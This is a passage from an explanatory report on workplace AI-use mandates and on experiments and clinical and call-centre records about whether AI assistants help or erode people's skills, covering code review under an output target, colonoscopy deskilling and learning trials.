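This is the best evidence that a requirement can do some good, though only for adoption. Cao and colleagues use "learned" to mean that staff found out how well the algorithm performed. They did not test whether three weeks without choosing teachers made anyone worse at choosing them. The tool was a button that gave no explanations, so it could hardly have taught anyone how to match a child with a teacher. An assistant that answers questions might teach more, or it might do more harm.

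### An order to double output

Counting queries is a crude way to push people towards AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set a target for results instead, asking engineers by email to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

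*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

Developers took up AI at different times, so He and colleagues could use difference-in-differences again, this time comparing the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12 per cent, and output kept rising with further use, to roughly 1.5 times its old level. The rest of the doubling came at once for everybody in early 2026. Better models or automated reviewers may have caused some of it, but the records can't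 separate their effects from those of other company-wide changes. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and some stricter statistical methods give a smaller effect.

The effect of the order itself is even harder to determine. Output rose by only about 10 per cent around the date of the email, and the whole company received the email at the same time. These records are therefore good evidence of what happens when developers use AI heavily under an output target, but weaker evidence that the target caused it. The same engineers with the same unlimited tools might have produced similar results without the order.

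As far as He and colleagues could tell, the developers didn't game the target. The easy way to inflate a count of pull requests is to split each change into several small ones, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of new features and bug fixes per developer more than doubled. People worked about one more day a month and did more outside normal hours, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests are harder to inflate than queries because colleagues won't merge one that does nothing.

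Starting to use AI was associated with higher output at every level of seniority. The gain was 27 per cent for the lowest grade of engineer, 42 per cent for senior engineers and 86 per cent for managers, who had previously written little code. Only the managers' gain clearly differs from the others. The junior engineers performed well by these figures, but the company had no comparable record of what they understood.

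### Less comment on each piece of work

He and colleagues' most useful evidence about learning concerns code review, where developers get much of their feedback. Pull requests more than tripled as the company's developers increased in number and output, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer's load doubled, and mentors describe the same strain in interviews.

| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | By April 2026 |
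|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer went on writing comments on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved in silence.

Judging by the averages, developers receive written comments on about as many pull requests as before, but they open many more. A developer who opened 21 pull requests a month and received comments on 39 per cent of them had comments on about eight. One who opens 44 and receives comments on 21 per cent has comments on about nine. The number without comments has risen from about 13 a month to about 35.

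Whether this hurts learning depends on what the developer gets from a comment. When the colleague who reviewed the fix to the March sales report asked whether the refunds report had the same fault, the developer had just spent hours on time zones, so she could make use of the question. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written. A developer who gets the same question about code that an assistant wrote may paste the question into the assistant. She might then learn less from nine comments a month than she used to learn from eight. The automated reviewers also write comments, though, and a developer may learn from reading them carefully.

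Reviewers learn from reviewing too, because it makes them read code they would otherwise never see. More people at this company were reviewing than before, and some were presumably seeing colleagues' work for the first time. But a reviewer can approve a change without comment and without reading much of it.

Pull requests with the AI label got about 9 per cent more comments from people and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. So reviewers were not neglecting AI-written code in particular, but there were too many pull requests. Because review changed for everyone at about the same time, He and colleagues have no comparison group and can describe the change but not show what caused it. Company policy was part of it, since managers began sending some code changes through automatic approval late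 in the period. A company with the same output but stricter rules about who reviews which code might have quite different results.

Nothing seemed wrong from the manager's side. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Ten months after the order, output showed no sign of the fall that the capability-trap model predicts. This is only weak evidence against the gloomier versions of the argument, because with AI writing most of the code, output could hold up for a long time while people's understanding of the code declined. He and colleagues note that their measures miss defects that take longer to appear, and that counts of pull requests leave out design, meetings and mentoring. They also note that review passes on knowledge as well as catching faults, but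 they did not measure how much knowledge it passed on.

### How common targets are

Most reports on AI targets describe individual employers, so it is hard to say what share of companies have them. He and colleagues mention the online-shop company Shopify, which made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some employers require workers to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. The article, which Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes at length, gives no estimate of how many.

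Arvind Karunakaran, who studies organisations at Stanford University and is the Post's main expert, argues that a mandate may raise productivity at first, but that over time staff feel devalued and look for ways to comply superficially. At the medical-device company, staff were already doing so within the first three months. Karunakaran also found that people are much more likely to use AI when employers present it as a chance to build skills and advance their careers, an argument he and his co-authors make in Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?*. The finding leaves open whether their skills then improve.

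In a survey by Gallup and the non-profit Jobs for the Future, which the Post cites, more than half of employees said they had less say over new technology at work than they wanted. WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get staff to use new tools, found that more than a third had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt them or take longer. But people who feel watched may not answer candidly. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are overstating how much AI has helped them. This is a good reason to trust logs over questionnaires, at least for how much people use AI.

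### Why companies changed course

Several employers have now loosened, dropped or reversed their targets, for different reasons.

| Employer | What changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese medical-device company, July 2025 | Cut the target from 200 queries to 100 | Staff said 200 took too long |
| Duolingo, by April 2026 | Dropped AI use from performance reviews | AI did not suit some of the work |
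| Amazon, by June 2026 | Closed its token leaderboard | Staff were inflating their counts |
| AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart, by June 2026 | Capped staff use of AI or spending on it | Cost |
| Amazon, October 2026 | Told engineers to judge when AI helps | More tokens do not mean more value |

Duolingo announced in April 2025 that it would assess employees on their use of AI. *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026) describes how von Ahn, the chief executive, came to think that the policy held people accountable for using a tool instead of for the outcome. Other employers still measure AI use but are trying to do it better. The marketing-software company Omnisend gives its outstanding AI users a raise of 2 to 4 per cent, and judges them by the time and money they save, the results they can demonstrate and how many colleagues adopt their methods.

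Amazon's staff gamed their leaderboard without the threat of a fine, and Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether a high ranking brought them much more than status. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the October guidelines advise engineers to embrace AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help. Amazon still measures AI use, however, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). An engineer who reads that more tokens are not better, but knows that the company still looks at the numbers, may reasonably decide to keep them up.

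The spending caps came from finance. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) estimates that the companies using AI most heavily spend $7,500 per employee per month, and attributes this to agents, which are assistants that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. The company that He and colleagues studied spent far less, but its monthly bill for one of its coding tools still rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

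None of these employers gave learning as a reason for its changes, though some of the changes could affect it. A developer at Duolingo can now trace a fault by hand without worrying about her AI score. But judging people on outcomes does not protect the time that tracing takes, and if outcomes mean finished tasks, it still rewards quick fixes. The software company's order to double output was an outcome target, and people made fewer comments under it.

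Spending caps could help or hurt learning. Asking an assistant why a date is wrong costs very little, while having an agent find the fault, fix it and test the fix can use many times as many tokens. A tight budget therefore discourages delegating more than asking. But if the deadline doesn't change, a junior developer may spend her whole allowance on getting the finished fix and have nothing left for questions.

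## Experiments on learning with an AI assistant

Nobody tested what the engineers at the software company could do without AI, but researchers have run many such tests on other people. They randomly assign some people to use an assistant, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance, and then compare how well both groups do without it.

Because the tests vary, researchers often express the gap between groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the better group outscores about 58 per cent of the other group when the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, and about 77 per cent when it is 0.74.

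### Trials in which people learned less

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, mostly professionals and freelancers, who used Python every week. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other code runs. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete solution on request. Afterwards they all took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code that uses it and finding faults in that code.

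The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 per cent, but 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 and 67 per cent in its summary of the trial, although the higher average is nearer 65 in its chart. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

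The AI group finished only slightly faster, in about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the group without AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while nobody with AI did. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on the questions about finding faults. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing them, much as the developer did when she traced the problem with the March sales report to an order dated 1 April. That fits Soderstrom and Bjork's conclusion that people often learn the most when they make the most errors in practice. But the experimenters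 didn't control how many errors people ran into, so they can't be sure that the number of errors caused the difference.

Neither group could ask a colleague, so the trial can't show what happens when an assistant replaces a mentor's answer rather than half an hour of working things out alone.

Using AI to write code can leave students with a poorer understanding of it for at least a couple of days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without AI and then answered questions about their code. Those without AI scored 53 per cent on average, compared with 41 per cent for those with it, and the gap was the same 48 hours later.

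Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three much larger trials with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. In one, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 73 per cent for the others, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The AI users also skipped more problems, 20 per cent against 11.

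Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this trial. To make sure that everybody could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed 41 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because the assistant could solve the problems for people who couldn't. Comparing the remaining groups therefore made AI look more harmful than it was.

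The researchers fixed this in a trial with 667 people by testing everyone on fractions before introducing the assistant. They also gave the group without AI a side panel of worked examples, and removed it when they removed the assistant. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, or 0.19 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. A third trial, on reading comprehension, again produced a gap of 0.42, but only 168 people remained in the analysis. Fan reports 0.42 for the whole set of trials, but 0.19 is the better estimate for fractions.

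Ten minutes with an assistant is very unlikely to make an adult forget fractions. People probably got less practice on the early problems and then put less effort into the last three. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They did not retest anyone later, so the effect may wear off within an hour.

### Trials in which people learned more

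Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the computer rooms could use ChatGPT, and supervisors watched all the rooms. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI.

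Students without AI answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly, and those with access to it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher. A week later, nearly all of them returned and took a surprise ten-question test. The group that had used AI still scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher.

About half of the gain remained after a week when measured in percentage points, and about three-quarters when measured in standard deviations. The fractions probably differ because luck affects scores less on a longer test, so they vary less. The later gain is less certain, since a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if AI made no difference.

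Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and when Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted it, the gain fell to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so its results are more trustworthy.

People can also learn from examples that AI writes. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked people to practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, even though they put in less effort. In a second experiment, people who only looked at an AI-written letter that they couldn't edit did just as well.

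An assistant can also act as a coach. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system commented on their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The learners did the task and the AI evaluated it, the reverse of a junior developer approving code that an assistant wrote.

Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected, AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. This is a reason to doubt any general claim that AI harms learning, but many experiments in the field use tutoring systems or restricted assistants, which few employers provide. Fan adds that one pooled analysis found substantial publication bias, meaning that disappointing results tend to stay unpublished, and that only a fifth of the 56 studies in a review had enough participants.

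### What people were trying to do

Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and told the programmers to finish as fast as they could. According to Anthropic, the programmers knew that a quiz would follow, but they earned nothing extra for doing well on it. Liu and colleagues also paid a flat fee and told people they would not be penalized for wrong answers.

The Middlebury students, by contrast, were told that their main task was to learn. Each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw, and nobody could leave early. Students with AI therefore spent as long on the subject as the others, about 33 minutes, but spent a little more of that time reading and searching and a little less writing. A junior developer with an afternoon deadline is more like the programmers than the students, because she will probably spend any time the assistant saves her on the next task.

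The tests also measured different things. The students had to recall and explain facts, which an assistant explains well, while the programmers had to find faults in code, a skill people may only improve by practicing it.

The learner's experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Among the programmers, however, those with AI scored lower on average than those without at every level of experience, and even people who had programmed for seven years or more were beginners at Trio.

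### Delegating and engaged use

People in the same trial used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 programmers who had the AI assistant into six groups.

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
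| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the top three rows, who mostly delegated, averaged about 33 per cent. The 12 in the bottom three rows, who were more engaged, averaged about 69 per cent, close to the score of the programmers without AI.

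Asking the assistant a lot is not enough to count as engaged use. The people who had it check and fix their code sent it between 5 and 15 messages each, yet they were the slowest and scored the lowest. A developer who keeps pasting each new error from the sales report into the assistant until the test passes is doing much the same. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it did not help either. But engaged use did not have to be slow, as the people who asked only about concepts finished less than three minutes after those who delegated everything.

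Contractor and Reyes found a similar split. Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but a week later, writing alone, they did slightly worse than those without it. This group was only 9 per cent of AI users, probably six or seven people. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations still scored better on the later test than students without AI.

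Delegation was more common in the trials in which people learned less:

| Trial | What people had reason to do | AI users who mostly delegated | Effect on scores without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish quickly | 50% | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, larger fractions trial | Get through the problems | 70% | −0.19 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learn the subject | 9%, and another 27% did so partly | +0.28, then +0.21 a week later |

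The three trials differ in too many ways to prove that delegation explains the results. The loss also did not increase consistently with the share of participants who delegated, since the fractions trial had the most delegation but a fairly small loss.

### People chose how to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin randomly chose which programmers got an assistant, but those programmers chose what to ask it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, and those who had it fix everything may have done so because they were already lost. Either would produce a gap in quiz scores even if how they used the assistant had no effect. Anthropic notes that the analysis does not establish that the patterns of use caused the scores.

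Random assignment does show that AI lowered the average score. The quiz scores can't show whose learning it harmed, because nobody knows what each programmer would have scored without AI. Programmers without the assistant averaged about 65 per cent. That average is compatible with at least two stories about the people who had it:

| | Score with AI | Effect of AI if both halves would have scored 65 without it | Effect of AI if they would have scored 80 and 50 |
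|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged half | 69 | +4 | −11 |
| Delegating half | 33 | −32 | −17 |

Engaged use protected people completely if both halves started out equally able. But if the engaged half were already the stronger programmers, AI harmed them too, and advising juniors to ask for explanations would prevent only part of the loss.

The larger fractions trial contains direct evidence of this kind of selection. Among people who had the assistant, the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, the 27 per cent who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, and the 12 per cent who had not used it solved 89 per cent. People who never had an assistant solved 77 per cent. Since both they and the people who ignored the assistant worked unaided, those who ignored it were presumably better at fractions or more determined,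 although an earlier test with three easy problems had shown no clear difference between the groups.

The results can be adjusted for the people who ignored the assistant. If about 12 per cent of the group without AI would also have ignored it and solved 89 per cent, the rest of that group must have solved about 75 per cent. The people who did use AI solved 68 per cent, so using it lowered their score by about seven percentage points on average. The same method can't separate the effects of hints and answers, because nobody knows which people in the group without AI would have asked for hints and which for answers.

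### Giving people a particular tool

Experimenters can choose which tool people get, though they can't control how hard people think. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues gave 54 computing students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variation on noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of five lines or fewer, so they had to write the game themselves.

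The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on questions about their own code, which they had to answer without looking at most of it. When everyone had to add features using only the limited chatbot, the agent group did little better than the others, despite starting from more complete games. This is stronger evidence about delegation than the patterns of use, because the tools were randomly assigned. The experiment tested how well students understood the code they had just produced, not whether they had become worse programmers. Both groups had some AI, so it also doesn't show how either tool compares with using no AI.

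Among students who used the limited chatbot, those who had done better on an earlier test of web programming built better games. Nearly all the students who used the agent built good games, so a manager would have learned little about them by looking at the games. Only their answers to questions about the code showed who understood it.

The students with the agent knew they understood their code less well than they might have, but they still preferred to use it. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." People who have not tried AI on a task may be worse at judging its effect on their learning. At Middlebury, students without AI guessed it would have raised their test scores by 25 points, more than six times the actual gain a week later. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3 points, which was about right.

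Today's assistants are more like agents than the chat window Shen and Tamkin used. The programmers in their study had to work out what to ask, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with tools that require less from the user. Better models may also give better explanations, but only to people who ask for them.

Experimenters have also tried to steer people towards engaged use of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes list six such trials, which gave some learners help such as a tutor that withheld answers, written advice or an instruction to take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of these was Bastani and colleagues' trial of a mathematics tutor that gave hints. In Franco and colleagues' trial, written advice persuaded learners to paste fewer questions into the assistant, but their exam scores did not rise.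 Delegating less therefore doesn't always lead to more learning, though the advice may also have been too weak to change how people thought.

### Deadlines and rewards for using AI

These trials support the claim that how people use AI affects their competence, but they provide much less evidence on whether pressure changes how people use it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that hurried junior staff may delegate more, but they told all participants to hurry, so they had no unhurried group for comparison. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary-school pupils who used AI for homework. The pupils who finished fastest had the largest losses in exams, while those who took as long as classmates without AI did just as well as those classmates. Because the pupils chose their own pace, these results don't show what effect pressure to hurry would have.

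In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay. Some had an AI chatbot throughout, some only for the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

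When people had 10 minutes, those with the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. When they had 30 minutes, those who started on their own tended to write better ones. Everyone then summarised the documents from memory. People who had started on their own remembered the documents much better with the longer deadline, but those who had the chatbot from the start did not. Giving a junior employee more time may therefore do little for their learning if they still turn to the assistant first.

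That trial shows what happens to people who have AI and little time. It can't show whether a deadline makes people delegate to the chatbot, because the experimenters decided when each person could use it. Remembering seven documents a few minutes later is also very different from being able to do a job.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an incentive. Its 124 participants solved logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects according to five rules. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of buying help from a simulated AI, and then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned a point, worth 15 cents during the middle stage. Each request for help showed the correct place of one object and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

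Delegation was more worthwhile when each request to the assistant deducted fewer points. People could delegate a whole puzzle with five requests, which left them half a point at the lower deduction but only a tenth of a point at the higher one. They made 6.7 requests on average at the lower deduction and 3.3 at the higher one. The table shows how much faster they became between the first and last stages, in correctly placed objects per minute.

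| Help in the middle stage | Gain in correct placements per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

We would expect this order if rewarding people for using AI reduces their learning, but the evidence is weak. Neither the difference in requests nor the difference in gains between the cheap-help group and the group without help was statistically significant. The difference was clearer in the last stage, when people who had been able to buy cheap help were as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had help.

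Wu and colleagues also found that the number of requests did not predict how much people improved. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time reasoning before they asked for help. They chose how long to do this, so the link may again reflect differences between people rather than a benefit of reasoning first. Still, the results suggest that an employer who counts queries will find out little about whether staff are learning.

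No experiment seems to have tested both whether pressure changes how people use an AI assistant and whether that change affects their competence. To do so, a trial would have to give every participant an assistant and set a tight deadline or a usage target for a random half. It would then record how all participants used the assistant and test them without it some weeks later.

Such a trial would need a lot of people. If a deadline moved 20% of people from engaged to delegating use, and each of them learned half a standard deviation less as a result, the average loss would be only 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably would take about 1,600 people in each of two groups. At the $150 that Shen and Tamkin paid each programmer, the fees alone would come to $480,000. An employer with several thousand staff could run the trial for less by randomly varying deadlines between teams, if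 it were willing to test people without AI.

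## Workplace records of what staff can do without the AI

Employers can sometimes learn what staff can do without AI from ordinary work records instead of a trial, because some people do the same job with AI on some days and without it on others. Two such sets of records show opposite results. After AI arrived in their clinics, Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. Call-centre agents worked faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it.

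### Colonoscopies without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

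The centres began using the software in late 2021. It was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did about half of their examinations without it. In the three months before it was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients examined without AI (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

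These 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. If they lost skill within three months, other experienced staff could too. But they kept finding about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per hundred examinations, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer growths. The fall in detection stayed about the same size after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were 60 or older, but the records gave no reason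 for the examination for more than a third of patients.

Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had changed their AI target with branches that had not yet changed it. Budzyń and colleagues had no centres without AI in the same months, so they couldn't account for any other changes in Polish clinics that winter.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, including a drop of 12 points from 39.7 per cent at one of them. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period will probably have a lower rate in the next, with or without AI, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

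Most of the loss also came from a few doctors. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The rate among the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for about two-thirds of those 39 patients. The rate among the 14 male doctors fell by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

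The most puzzling result is the detection rate on days with AI, which was 25.3 per cent. That is higher than the 22.4 per cent without AI in the same months, but lower than the 28.4 per cent before the doctors had any software. Randomised trials had led people to expect AI to raise the rate by about eight points. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful whether or not they were using AI, or perhaps the winter's patients had fewer adenomas. If the patients did have fewer adenomas, that would also explain part of the fall on days without AI.

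In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across, whether or not it was an adenoma. The table shows the Norwegian results beside the Polish ones. The Polish figures for days with and without AI come from the same three months.

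| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Three of the experienced Norwegian doctors did better after the software was removed, and three did worse. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI and seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Those three had started with the lowest detection rates, so the later total was weighted towards doctors who had found more growths from the start. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, almost none of the gain remained.

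This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The statistical range for the experienced Norwegians includes a fall of about five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues also left out growths smaller than 5 mm, which the Polish doctors may have been missing. The software made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

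Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the other Norwegian researchers suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. The harm may be a temporary effect of switching between working with and without AI that wears off once doctors stop using it.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline and those who were already good at finding growths improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. But three years of ordinary practice could improve doctors' detection enough to hide some harm from AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

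### When the call-centre assistant crashed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answer small businesses' technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most work in the Philippines. From late 2020 the company gave some agents an assistant, built on a GPT language model, that suggested replies and links to technical documents during each chat. Agents could send, edit or ignore its suggestions. Its developers had trained it on past chats, including those of the company's best agents.

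Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

These figures measure performance. To find out whether agents had learned anything, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied outages of the assistant, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. That morning, the share of chats in which the assistant made no suggestion rose from the usual 30 to 40 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

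The researchers used the AI company's fault reports to identify large outages, then compared the length of chats during those outages with their length before agents had the assistant. Chats averaged about 43 minutes before the assistant arrived. They were 10 to 15 per cent shorter than that when it was working and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages.

Taken literally, this means the agents were quicker without the assistant than with it, which is hard to believe. Outages were rare and didn't happen at random, so the chats during them may have been easier than usual. Two other patterns make the learning explanation more convincing:

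- Agents whose assistant failed one month after they got it were not much faster than before they had it. Those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.
- Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely in their first month kept their speed during outages. Those who had mostly ignored it were no faster during outages than before they had it, even after months of access.

Easier chats probably don't explain why agents who followed the assistant's advice were faster during outages, because agents who ignored it were not. But agents who follow advice may be quicker learners in general. The estimates are also imprecise, and they cover only the length of chats, because the company did not record whether the agent solved the problem in each one. A chat can be short because the agent hurried the customer away. And an outage of a few hours can't show how much people would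 remember a year after losing the tool.

Even so, this is the best evidence from a real workplace that using an AI assistant can teach people something. Managers at the company met each agent once a week and could discuss only a few chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that busy managers often just tell an agent to be quicker, without explaining how. The assistant did part of what a mentor does for a new agent by making specific suggestions during the chat, when the agent could see at once how the customer reacted.

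### Why the two workplaces differ

The obvious explanation is a difference in experience. A new agent can learn a lot from the habits of the company's best agents, while a doctor with 28 years of practice probably has little to learn from a box on a screen. After the company introduced the assistant, less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones, although some of the similarity must come from agents sending the same suggestions.

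The most skilled agents resolved slightly fewer of their customers' problems with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. They nevertheless followed its suggestions more often over the months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that top agents may accept an adequate suggestion to avoid the effort of writing a better one. These losses occurred while agents were using the assistant, and the outage results don't separate experienced agents from new ones, so nobody knows whether the best agents also got worse at working without it. But for experienced staff, the results from the two workplaces differ less than they first appear to.

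Experience can't be the whole explanation, because the less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI and then kept no clear gain. The kind of help probably matters too. A call-centre agent reads a complete reply and can reuse it with the next customer who has the same problem. A doctor who sees a box around a growth learns where that growth is, but not how to search the rest of the bowel. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had detection software. The doctors may have been waiting for the box to appear.

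This would also explain how such experienced doctors could get worse so quickly. Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because they did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, not counting the first hundred examinations at each centre, compared with 795 in the earlier one. More likely, they had got used to waiting for the software and kept doing so on days when it was off. If so, they may have become less attentive without losing their competence.

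Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, take a more favourable view, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably spots growths, doctors can spend less effort on spotting them and more on other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. This is reasonable in principle, but even with AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before AI was introduced, so the records show no gain to make up for the loss.

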